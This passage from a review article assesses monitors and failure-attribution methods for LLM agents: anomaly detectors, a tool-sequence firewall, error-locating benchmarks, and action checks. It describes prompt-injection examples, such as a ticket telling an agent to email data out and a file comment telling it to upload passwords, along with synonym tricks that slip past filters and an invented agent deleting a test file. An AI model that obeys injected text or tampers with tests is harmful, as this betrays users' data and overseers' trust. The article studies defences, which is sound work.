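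Liu and colleagues required a matching description of the error as well as the right step number because models in early tests scored about 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying what was wrong. This suggests that the data contain clues to the error's position that are unrelated to the error itself. Possible clues include the pipeline's preference for middle steps and a change in writing style where the language model takes over from the original run.

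The untrained models were also a weak comparison because, at 4 to 8 billion parameters, they were far smaller than the leading models of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models fail to locate errors "regardless of model scale", but they tested the effect of scale only by comparing a 4-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one. A much larger model might do considerably better without this training.

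Fine-tuning the larger model gave a macro-F1 of 79.0%, slightly worse than TrajAD. Training the smaller one on 50,000 samples gave 85.3%, better than training it on the whole data set. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score on the whole data set to negative transfer, meaning that some of the extra data interfered with what the model had learned. The difference could also be ordinary variation between training runs, in which case gaps of three or four points in these results don't mean much.

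A more demanding test left all embodied tasks out of the training data and then tested the detector on them:

| Detector, tested on embodied tasks | Macro-F1 | Error located |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.9% | 11.5% |
| Trained on the other four domains | 83.1% | 38.3% |
| Trained on all five domains | 83.8% | 52.5% |

TrajAD's ability to detect errors carried over almost completely to the new domain, and its ability to locate them carried over in part. This makes it unlikely that TrajAD just memorised what normal runs look like in each domain. But the same pipeline produced the errors in all five domains, so a detector that had learned to recognise patterns specific to that pipeline would also work in the new domain.

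Liu and colleagues present TrajAD as a monitor that would check a run every few steps, rewind it to just before the error and let the agent retry. They never ran this procedure. Their experiments measure how well it detects and locates errors in stored runs, so they can't show whether rewinding would help agents complete tasks. A monitor would also have to judge unfinished runs, which is probably harder than judging finished ones.

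### Trajectory Guard

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) presents a detector designed to be fast enough to check every run as it happens. The detector reads only the user's task and a list of steps, such as "Check roaming charges" or a tool call with its inputs. It isn't given what the tools returned, so it can't detect that an agent ignored a failed test.

To make the test data, GPT-5 inserted one to three invalid steps into good runs. In one example, a telecom customer wants to check roaming charges, add international calling, upgrade a phone and transfer a landline number. The corrupted version adds steps to search for new applications to download and check for scheduled tower maintenance.

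Advani's first approach was to convert each step into an embedding, average the embeddings over the run, and apply standard methods for finding outliers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Averaging hides odd steps, because in a run of n steps, a step at distance d from the average of the others shifts the average by only d/n. Averaging also ignores order, so the result is the same whether the agent tests before or after editing.

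The best of these methods had an F1 of 0.69, and the other two scored 0.55 and 0.53. The test set contained 836 corrupted runs and 1,000 good ones, so a detector that flagged every run would have scored 0.63.

Trajectory Guard keeps the steps in order and compares them with the task, using a network with two branches, or towers:

- The task tower turns the user's task into a list of 128 numbers.
- The trajectory tower reads the steps one at a time, updating a summary after each, and also ends with 128 numbers. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original steps from this summary.

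Training minimises the sum of two errors:

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The contrastive part teaches the network which runs belong to which tasks. It compares the distance D between a task and its own run with the distance between that task and a run taken from another task:

L_contrastive = max(0, D(task, own run) − D(task, other run) + 1)

If the task is at a distance of 0.4 from its own run and 1.1 from the other, the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero when the task's own run is closer by at least 1. The reconstruction part is the average squared difference between the original steps and the rebuilt ones. The network is trained only on good runs, so it gets better at rebuilding familiar sequences, and an incoherent run should produce a larger error.

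Both parts appear useful. On a validation set with equal numbers of good and corrupted runs, the F1 was 0.82 with the contrastive part alone, 0.75 with reconstruction alone and 0.92 with both. On the test set, the full detector had a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.92. GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, also scored 0.92, and Gemini Flash 1.5 scored 0.95, so the main advantage of Trajectory Guard is speed. It takes 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, while the judges Advani called over the internet took 557 to 735 milliseconds.

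F1 falls from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more. Advani attributes the drop to the fixed-size summary, which describes every run with 128 numbers, whatever its length. Many real runs are far longer than 11 steps. The runs collected in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) average 29.3 steps on customer-service tasks and 119.7 on SWE-Bench Pro.

Advani also tested the detector on two outside data sets whose anomalies GPT-5 had not written. Recall was 0.86 on 3,802 runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 0.92 on 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of multi-agent failures. But neither test set contains any normal runs, so these results can't show that Trajectory Guard distinguishes good runs from bad ones outside its own data. A detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 1. The reconstruction error tends to rise on anything unlike the training data, and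 these logs come from different systems, so the detector might well have flagged good runs from those systems just as often.

### A firewall built from permitted sequences

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, which blocks tool calls that don't fit an agent's usual sequences. The idea comes from computer security, where Forrest and colleagues showed in 1996 that short sequences of system calls (requests to the operating system) could characterise a Unix program's normal behaviour, so an unfamiliar sequence might reveal a break-in. Praetor looks at four tool calls at a time, like the action 4-grams described earlier, but uses them as a list of allowed sequences.

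Dang built the profile of a 15-tool customer-service agent from 400 runs known to contain no attack. For each call, Praetor records the tool and up to three tools used before it as a state. It notes which calls followed each state and with what inputs, and discards states with fewer than three of these observations. During a live run, it blocks any call that never followed the current state in the profile. It also blocks a call unless its numbers fall within 5% of the range seen before, its categories match earlier ones exactly, and its free text is close in meaning to earlier text.

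Suppose a customer-service agent always reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. An attacker submits a ticket with a hidden instruction to email data to an outside address immediately. Sending email is part of the agent's job and the address is valid, so a filter that checks each call separately might let the email through. Praetor would block it, because in the profile an email never directly follows reading a ticket. At a typical point in this agent's work, the profile permits only about two of the 15 tools.

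Dang tested Praetor on a benchmark of simulated attacks, alongside Aegis, a firewall that mostly examines calls one at a time:

| Agent's work | Defence | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Three structured workflows | None | 79.0% |
| Three structured workflows | Aegis | 12.8% |
| Three structured workflows | Praetor | 2.2% |
| Travel planning | Praetor | 8.6% |
| Open-ended research | Praetor | 12.6% |

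Praetor's advantage over Aegis was clearest for attempts to steal data over several steps. In the structured workflows, Aegis missed 35% of these attempts, while Praetor missed none of 3,000. A simple list of permitted tools would also have stopped some of them, because 42% of the attempts involving the customer-service agent ended in a tool that the agent never normally uses.

This method is less suited to open-ended work because the agent has many more legitimate ways to proceed. With 15 tools, there are 15⁴ = 50,625 possible sequences of four, but a typical customer-service profile keeps only about 450 states, so an unfamiliar sequence is fairly suspicious. The research agent has 64 tools and about 16.8 million possible sequences, and it might reasonably search, read and calculate in many different orders. The 500 training runs can cover only a small part of these, so the firewall has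 to either block some legitimate work or permit so many sequences that an attack can use permitted ones.

Praetor also can't check whether a familiar action is sensible. It would allow the "+ 1" edit in the page-count example, since editing the code after reproducing a bug is normal. If good runs sometimes repeat a search, the profile permits repeated searching, so Praetor wouldn't reliably catch loops either. Dang notes that an attacker could exploit this by making an agent read tickets 100 times in a row. Attackers can also replace words with synonyms, which got 18% of malicious inputs past the text check. Requiring exact matches for sensitive inputs such as file paths cut this to 0.4%, provided the operator's list of sensitive inputs was complete.

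Praetor also caused 2 of 100 legitimate tasks to fail by blocking a call they needed (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7.0%). When Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools without updating the profile, 24% of legitimate tasks failed. Adding 350 sequences approved by a person reduced this to 3.8%, with an estimated workload of almost nine hours. An agent whose tools change every month would need a lot of this maintenance.

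### When anomalies are rare

Nearly half the runs in Trajectory Guard's test set were anomalous. The detector's precision would be lower where anomalies are rarer, and the published figures are enough to estimate the drop.

With a recall of 0.91, the detector caught about 761 of the 836 anomalies. These made up 94% of its alarms, so about 49 of its roughly 809 alarms were false. The false-alarm rate across the 1,000 normal runs was therefore about 4.9%.

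Write p for the share of runs that are anomalous, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate. Then:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

For 10,000 runs, with r = 0.91 and f = 0.049:

| Anomalous runs | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,820 | about 390 | 82% |
| 5% | 455 | about 460 | 50% |
| 1% | 91 | about 480 | 16% |

If 5% of real runs are anomalous, about half the alarms are false. This might be acceptable when a person reviews the flagged logs, but much less so if every alarm interrupts the agent.

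TrajAD would do considerably worse. Its macro-F1 of 81.8% on a balanced test set means it misclassifies roughly 18% of runs. If it makes mistakes equally often on good and bad runs, then in 10,000 runs with a 5% anomaly rate it would catch 410 anomalies and raise about 1,710 false alarms, so only about one alarm in five would be right. Praetor has the same problem despite its low error rate. If one task in 1,000 involves an attack, about 20 good tasks would fail for each attack it had a chance to stop. That could still be worthwhile if a successful attack does enough damage.

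The share of runs that count as anomalous depends heavily on the definition. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with TrajAD, collected ordinary runs of the OpenClaw agent and labelled 14.8% of its test set as anomalous. At that rate, Trajectory Guard's precision would be about 77%.

A single F1 score doesn't show how many more anomalies a detector would miss if an operator raised the threshold to reduce false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates detectors of malicious instructions, therefore recommends reporting the share of attacks a detector catches at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. This seems like good advice for anomaly detectors generally.

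### Do injected errors resemble natural ones?

All these calculations assume that the detector would work as well on natural errors as on injected ones. There are several reasons to doubt this.

In TrajBench, a language model writes everything after the error and has to stay consistent with it. In a real run, the next tool result might expose the mistake, and the agent might notice and recover. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) avoids scripted endings by placing interceptors between running agents and their tools or models. The interceptors introduce a fault, such as a delayed response or a forced repetition of the same call, and the agents then continue by themselves. But most of these faults come from the agent's surroundings, such as a tool timing out. An interceptor can't easily make an agent misjudge how to round a page count.

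The "known" labels can also be wrong. The detector of malicious instructions in *DriftNet* (2026) missed 12 attacks in a test of 1,722 synthetic runs. In nine of the 12, the step that supposedly contained the malicious instruction had no readable instruction in it. A record of where a program inserted a fault also doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong there. If a tool returns a false account balance, an agent that believes it may be behaving sensibly. *SSCBench* (2026) argues that relying on such a fault can be counted as the agent's error only if valid evidence against it was visible before the agent first used it.

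Natural faults may also differ in kind from injected ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compares injected and real faults in data pipelines and tests how well AI agents diagnose them. The two sets shared no fault categories. The injected faults covered various structural problems, while almost all the real ones were logic mistakes that produced no error message. But the real faults were easier for GPT-5, which found the cause of 70% of them, compared with 43% of the injected ones. The real set contained only 10 incidents. The agents were also diagnosing faults they hadn't caused, so the results are only indirect evidence about detecting an agent's own errors.

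*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors on injected and natural agent failures. Like Trajectory Guard, these monitors learn only from good runs and raise an alarm when later steps look unusual. They often did well on injected faults. Across nine sets of runs with real tools, the main monitor caught 48% to 100% of injected loops.

Dubey then ran agents 30 times without injecting anything, using a setting that makes the model's output more random. Eleven runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without giving an answer, in three it made up a count, and in one it gave an answer that its retrieved information didn't support. The monitors' AUROC on these runs was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than guessing. They caught one of the three made-up counts. Even after recalibration for the more random setting, they raised false alarms on 36% of good runs.

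The monitors did badly on this test, but with only 11 failures, an AUROC in this range could easily be chance. The extra randomness also made good runs look unusual, so the test changed more than the source of the errors. A much simpler check worked better on the most common failure, silent stops. It flagged runs whose final step was empty or an unfinished tool call, and it caught all seven silent stops with no false alarms.

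In a larger test on 1,882 runs from another project's data set, the monitor's AUROC was 0.745. But with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging 5% of runs at random would catch. Dubey explains that 61% of these failures ended within three steps of the error, before the monitor had enough evidence. So a decent AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector is useful at a false-alarm rate an operator could tolerate.

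OpenClawBench takes a different approach by training a detector on natural anomalies. Liu, Liu and colleagues collected 31,264 runs from agents built on six models, without corrupting any of them. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labelled the runs for faults such as ignoring an error or changing data before resolving an ambiguity. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on runs with confident labels and compared it with two untrained models:

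| Detector | Precision | Recall | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 24% | 81% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 29% | 81% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 66% | 81% | 18.2% |

The untrained models flagged far too many runs, whereas those tested on TrajBench tended to accept bad runs as normal. The two studies used different models and prompts, so this difference can't be attributed to injected errors alone. It does show that a correction that helps on one data set, such as making a detector more likely to flag runs, could hurt on another.

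Much of the advantage from training may come from learning what the researchers count as an anomaly. When Liu, Liu and colleagues added their definitions of anomalies to the prompt, GPT-5.4's F1 on 300 human-labelled runs rose from 0.29 to 0.56, and MiniMax-M3's rose from 0.30 to 0.70. Operators considering training a detector should probably first try prompting a strong model with detailed definitions.

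The labels are rather uncertain, and this difficulty is what makes injected errors attractive. People judged 25 of the 300 runs to be anomalous, but the two annotators initially disagreed about 22. The language model's labels matched the final human verdict on 280 runs (93.3%), only five more than if it had labelled every run normal.

One way around it is to use tasks in which the right answer at every step is known. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) does this with virtual escape rooms, where teams of agents solve a chain of puzzles. The agents make their own mistakes, and a program labels each action by comparing its output with the correct one. In the data used to test detectors, 19.7% of 17,180 actions were wrong.

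Among the 25 detectors they tested, training on labelled errors made a large difference:

| What the detector learned from | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| No labels | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | 0.70 |
| Labels for 5% of the errors | 0.80 |
| Labels for all the errors in the training data | 0.88 |

The gap between the second and third rows counts against methods like Trajectory Guard that learn only what normal runs look like. It also suggests that labeling a small number of errors by hand could be an easier alternative to injecting thousands of them. In this data set, 5% of the training errors is only about 135 examples. However, escape rooms have a fixed sequence of actions and unambiguous answers, so a detector for agents doing open-ended work might need many more.

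Even with natural errors and exact labels, the detectors had trouble with the errors that matter most. On average, they performed close to chance at spotting mistakes in planning which puzzle to attempt. Ma and colleagues also found that when one error led to others, the detectors were generally slightly worse at catching the original error than the same kind of error in isolation, while errors in the middle of the chain became easier to catch. An alarm may therefore point to a consequence several steps after the mistake that needs correcting.

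## Finding the decisive error in real failed runs

Unlike the escape rooms, ordinary tasks don't have a known right answer at every step, so when a real run fails, someone has to read the log and decide which step caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution, and they test whether a model can pick the same step as the people who labelled the run.

### What makes an error decisive

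Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistaken action at step t, replace it with a correct one, keep the earlier steps and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the decisive error.

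Identifying the decisive error is harder when a run contains two independent errors. Suppose an agent has to add up two invoices. At step 3 it reads the first as £120 instead of £210, and at step 7 it reads the second as £54 instead of £45. If the rest of the run stays the same, correcting either step alone still gives a wrong total, so neither error is decisive, although together they caused the failure.

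Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the later actions adjust "to ensure correctness". Correcting step 3 then also corrects step 7, so step 3 is decisive. But with this assumption, the definition, read literally, picks out the first mistake of any kind, even a harmless one. If the agent had mistyped a file name at step 1 and fixed it at step 2, step 1 would count as decisive, because correcting it and making every later step right would also turn the failure into a success.

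Other researchers have changed the definition. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first failure from which the agent never recovers, which is step 3 in the invoice run. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed, which is steps 3 and 7. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also marks both steps, because it counts every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure.

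It is more direct to correct step 3, restart the agent from there and see whether it succeeds. If the agent misreads the second invoice 60% of the time, the correction raises its chance of success from zero to 40%, so an error can be more or less decisive. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about why an agent failed should rest on reruns like this, or on a method validated against them. Some methods do rerun the agent. *DoVer* (2025), for example, edits a message at the suspected error and resumes the run. But many studies define the cause by what a correction would do, then have a person or model guess the correction's effect from the log.

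Reruns can also mislead if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, then compared runs resumed from the saved copies with the original runs. With a 5% tool failure rate, 9 of the 24 resumed runs diverged, and with a 20% rate, 20 did. The copies had left out the random number generator's position, and including it removed every difference. A fixed program chose the actions in this test and the final scores never changed, so it's unclear how much the problem would affect a real agent.

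### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which agents with different roles take turns. The agents had to answer questions that require work such as searching the web or reading files. An algorithm designed the agent teams for 126 of the runs, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step in each run, which took them about 84 hours in total.

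This data set, Who&When, tests whether a language model can recover those labels. Zhang and colleagues tried three strategies with GPT-4o:

- Whole log at once: the model reads everything, then names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model chooses the half of the log that contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

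The table gives accuracy when the model didn't know the right answer to the task.

| Strategy | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log was the best strategy for identifying the agent that made the decisive error, but in short runs all three strategies were worse than random guessing at finding the step where the error occurred. Telling the model the correct answer to the task raised the step-by-step strategy's accuracy at finding that step on these runs to 25.5%.

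Finding the decisive error in a long run is hard partly because small errors of judgement add up. In the long runs, the decisive error comes after about 15 other steps on average. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, its chance of accepting 15 sound steps in a row is 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%. Binary search needs about seven decisions for a 130-step run. If each decision is right 90% of the time, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%.

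Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models by prompting them directly. The models found the exact step in 43% to 52% of short runs and 25% to 39% of long ones. GPT-5.6 Terra was best on short runs and Claude Opus 4.8 on long ones. The scores imply that the test had only 28 long runs, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8 on those runs is about 24% to 58%.

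*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, used a more elaborate method and reached similar accuracy with other models. It found the exact step in 49% to 53% of all 184 runs, depending on which of three models it used. With the best of these, GLM-5.2, accuracy fell to 17.2% on runs of more than 32 steps. As of October 2026, the best methods find the labelled step in about half of the runs, and considerably less often in long ones.

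### Checking rules at each step

Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, writes rules for the task and checks the log against them. It bases some rules on the tool descriptions and any policy the agent has to follow, and others on the task and the steps so far. Each rule specifies when it applies and what must then be true. In one retail run, the agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a rule that counts the available options in the tool's response and compares the count with the number the agent gave.

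A program checks rules about structured data, and a language model checks the other rules. Another model then reads the run and the list of violations, and chooses the first violation that explains the failure. It can ignore violations that seem irrelevant.

Barke and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on 170 failed runs that they had labelled themselves:

| Source of runs | Number | Median steps | Judge alone | AgentRx |
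|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Other data sets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 75% over an adapted Who&When method. Compared with the same judge working alone, the gains range from two to 13 percentage points, and the 13-point gain on the retail runs amounts to five runs. The AgentRx column also shows the best of several variants for each source, picked using the same runs they are scored on, which probably overstates AgentRx's performance. The best variant on cloud incidents used only a checklist of failure types, without rule violations.

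Violations can also draw attention to a consequence of the error instead of the error itself. In one run, Magentic-One's coordinating agent hallucinated that a PDF had downloaded and based its plan on that. AgentRx instead identified a safety filter blocking a request much later, at step 51, as the decisive error.

### Following an error through a graph

A dependency graph can separate an error from its consequences. Each step is a point, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the second uses something the first produced.

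Deng and colleagues give an example from Who&When in which a team of agents has to count the films that appear in two rankings:

1. At step 12, the web-browsing agent retrieves a table of films.
2. At step 16, an assistant uses the table to compare the two rankings.
3. At step 19, the team answers that they share five films. The right answer is six.

The graph is 12 → 16 → 19. The wrong answer first becomes visible at step 19, so the search starts there and follows the arrows back. Step 19 only repeats the count from step 16, so it isn't the source. Step 16 relies on the table from step 12, which correctly puts *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, the assistant left out *Demon Slayer* and put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten. Correcting this gives six shared films. Step 12 has nothing to correct, so step 16 is the decisive error,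 which matches the human label.

DeFA builds two such graphs. One covers all the dependencies in the run, and the other traces where suspicious steps got their information and how later steps used it. A language model then compares the candidates and picks one. FALAT also gives each arrow a type. In the film example, 12 → 16 would be an "error shift", because step 16 introduces a new mistake, and 16 → 19 would be a "follow-up", because step 19 only builds on that mistake. Other types mark errors that a later step corrects or that have no further effect, so FALAT can discard them.

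FALAT also writes down how the task should be done before it reads the agent's intermediate steps. Rafi and colleagues designed it this way because a run can be perfectly consistent with a false assumption made near the start. FALAT's best scores are 46.0% on the short Who&When runs and 29.1% on the long ones.

The best evidence that the arrows help is an experiment in which Deng and colleagues removed them from the final decision but kept the same candidate steps. Accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, or 23 fewer correct answers across 184 runs. The candidate list also limits accuracy, since it contained the labelled step in only 83.2% of runs.

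However, the advantage mostly disappears if finding a step close to the error is good enough. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeFA came within three steps of the label in 69.0% of runs, while the same model given the whole log did so in 72.8%. FALAT with GPT-5.4 Mini came within five steps in 43.1% of the long runs, the same rate Zhang and colleagues got in 2025 by giving GPT-4o the whole log. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may gain little from building a graph, which takes DeFA almost nine model calls per run.

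A graph also doesn't show which of two independent errors was decisive. In the invoice example, arrows run from both misreadings to the wrong total. A method might find both, but Who&When accepts only one step as the answer. Rafi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be less precise when several errors interact.

### Learning from runs without labelled steps

Labelling steps is slow, so some methods use runs for which only the outcome is known. Yeh and colleagues trained OAT on 100 successful runs. Like Trajectory Guard, it turns steps into embeddings and learns to rebuild normal sequences, but it measures the rebuilding error at each step separately and flags the steps with the largest errors as possible causes of the failure. They report F1 scores 20% higher than prompting methods on the kind of task OAT was trained on and 7% higher on other tasks. OAT is also 200 to 5,000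 times faster than those methods.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for OAT on Who&When. With one of the paper's two models, OAT found the exact step in 16.7% of short runs and 10.1% of long runs. Zhang and colleagues' figure for random guessing on short runs was 19.1%. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Yeh and colleagues, who let OAT mark several steps per run and gave it partial credit. But OAT's success by that measure doesn't carry over to naming the single decisive step.

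Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' own method, SOAP, learns from failed runs. Most steps in a failed run are still ordinary, so SOAP looks for the main patterns across all the steps and gives a high suspicion score to steps that fit a chosen group of patterns poorly. The most suspicious step is often a consequence of the error, such as a failed retry, so SOAP then passes some of the suspicion back to earlier steps:

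new score = own score + γ × average score of later steps that depend on it

The average gives more weight to later steps that depend more on the earlier one. SOAP estimates this dependence from the model's attention, which measures how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text.

Suppose a wrong click scores 2, a harmless step after it scores 1, and the wrong final answer scores 3. All of the harmless step's attention goes to the click, while the final answer's attention is split 80% to the click and 20% to the harmless step. With γ = 0.6, the click's new score is 2 + 0.6 × (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 3) / 1.8 ≈ 3.1, which puts it ahead of the final answer. The harmless step's score also rises, to 2.8, so this correction can move harmless steps up the ranking too.

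With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of short runs and 34.5% of long ones. The best prompting method scored 39.7% and 21.8% with the same model. SOAP does need some labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a fifth of the labelled runs to choose its settings, including which group of patterns to use. On short runs, before any suspicion was passed back, using the chosen group instead of all the patterns raised accuracy from 12.2% to 39.2%.

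Another score that needs no labels compares how likely a model is to take an action before and after reinforcement learning. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li et al., 2026) reports that this score comes close to the step accuracy of a method trained for failure attribution.

### What models rely on when they name a step

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models that misidentify the decisive error step still represent the correct one internally. For each of seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores each step from the model's internal activations. On short runs, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the correct step at most 14.3% of the time when prompted, while the probe identified it 47.6% of the time.

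They then looked at attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the text. Some heads, which they call locators, tend to focus on the decisive step just before the model answers. Others, called writers, contribute most to the step number the model gives, right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the two groups are poorly connected, so the writers determine the answer with little information from the locators. When they took a vote among the locators and steered the writers towards the winning step, Qwen's accuracy rose to 30.2%.

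This shows that the models contain useful information that their answers don't reflect. It is weaker evidence about how they normally choose a step, because the intervention pushes them towards the locators' choice. Better answers therefore mainly show that the locators' votes are accurate. It is still unknown what the writers rely on without the intervention.

The probe also had an advantage over the prompted model because it was trained on labelled runs, so it may have learned where annotators tend to place the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the label as the main confound in this kind of test, so it reports how much a method improves on a position-only baseline. A probe trained only on step numbers would show how much of the 47.6% is due to position.

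In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the five commercial models scored 25% to 39% on long runs, and the small open models scored 0% to 11%. These results are less discouraging than the paper's conclusion that larger models alone won't close the gap.

### How far disagreement limits the scores

Even a perfect method can't score 100% if the labels are partly arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. If 25% were uncertain and another panel would have decided half of them differently, a method that always matched the second panel's labels would score about 87%. Even if 30% were uncertain and all of those were wrong, a perfect method would score 70%. Uncertain labels therefore probably don't explain why the best methods score around 50%, although a perfect method's score could be lower for long runs, where labelling is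 harder.

Barke and colleagues report much better agreement. Three people independently labelled 30 runs, with an average Cohen's κ of 0.89. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

However, they present the result as evidence that their failure categories are clear, so it may not apply to identifying the exact step. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a different benchmark with a reported 89.1% agreement on 8,509 steps, but its annotators only had to label each step correct, neutral or incorrect, which is easier than deciding which of several errors made the run fail.

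Different definitions can also produce different labels for the same run. Barke and colleagues relabelled 44 Who&When runs and describe one in which the original label marks a failure that the agents recovered from by switching tools. Their label marks a later error, an invented file path, from which the run couldn't recover. Counting how often the two sets of labels differ on these 44 runs would show how serious this problem is.

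Injected errors avoid such disputes, and DeFA scores 76% to 80% on them. But they can leave clues to their location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that in one system from that benchmark, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the injected error.

Small differences between methods mean little. With 184 runs and a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±7 percentage points, not counting uncertainty about the labels.

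### Only failed runs

Every run in Who&When and the AgentRx benchmark failed, so the scores don't measure false alarms. Trajectory Guard's tests on outside data have the same limitation.

OAT, for example, can set its threshold from the scores of steps in successful runs. If 5% of those steps exceeded the threshold, independently of one another, about 79% of successful 30-step runs would contain at least one flagged step (1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79). That false alarm rate does little harm when a developer already knows that the run failed, but it would be far too high for a monitor.

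## Checking actions against stated reasoning and the user's goal

Before an agent takes an action, a monitor can use the log to check it in two ways. A thought-action check tests whether the action carries out the thought the agent has just written, and a goal check tests whether it serves the task the user set. Neither check can show whether the written thought is what led the model to act.

The two checks often disagree, as these invented steps from the page-count bug show:

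| Thought | Action | Thought-action check | Goal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one page should fix this. | Append `+ 1` | Pass | Pass |
| Run the tests. | Open `pager.py` | Fail | Pass |
| A comment in this file says to upload the passwords. Do that. | Upload the passwords | Pass | Fail |
| Refine the rounding fix. | Delete the test file | Fail | Fail |

The "+ 1" edit is wrong, but it passes both checks because it follows the agent's plan and is meant to fix the bug. Opening `pager.py` is sensible, so blocking it because of a careless thought would only slow the agent down.

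*SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models to reason about images, illustrates the first problem. Its prompt for judging consistency instructs the judge to accept the answer 3 if the reasoning claims that 1 + 1 = 3. This is a reasonable way to measure consistency, but a monitor that used it would approve any wrong plan the agent carried out faithfully.

Goal checks are also lenient about mistakes. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, count an action as aligned if it meets three conditions:

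- It serves the user's instruction, not an instruction from elsewhere.
- It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
- It could reasonably contribute to the task, directly or indirectly.

An inefficient or unsuccessful action can meet all three. To reject the "+ 1" edit, the checker would have to work out how to round a page count, which means solving part of the task itself.

### How a goal check works

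In most designs, a second language model reads the task, the history and the proposed action. Task Shield, which Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built for agents that call tools, works as follows:

1. The checking model lists the instructions in the user's message, such as "book a meeting room for the team discussion".
2. When the agent proposes a tool call, the model scores how much the call would contribute to each instruction, from 0 to 1.
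3. A program adds up the scores. If c₁, c₂, …, cₖ are the call's contributions to the user's k instructions, its total is C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ.
4. If C is zero, Task Shield blocks the call, tells the agent what was wrong with it and repeats what the user asked for. The agent can then propose something else.

If the user wants to book a room, Task Shield gives a high score to looking up which rooms are free, even though the lookup doesn't book anything. If the user wants to share a budget, searching recent files for it gets a medium score as a reasonable attempt. If the user asked for an email to Alice, emailing Bob contributes nothing, so Task Shield blocks it.

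Task Shield also examines instructions that appear in tool results. If the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list and the list contains "pay electricity bill", paying the bill is part of the job. The same instruction would be suspicious on a web page that the user wanted summarised. A fixed list of permitted actions is therefore not enough, because the checker has to determine how much authority the user meant to give to other sources.

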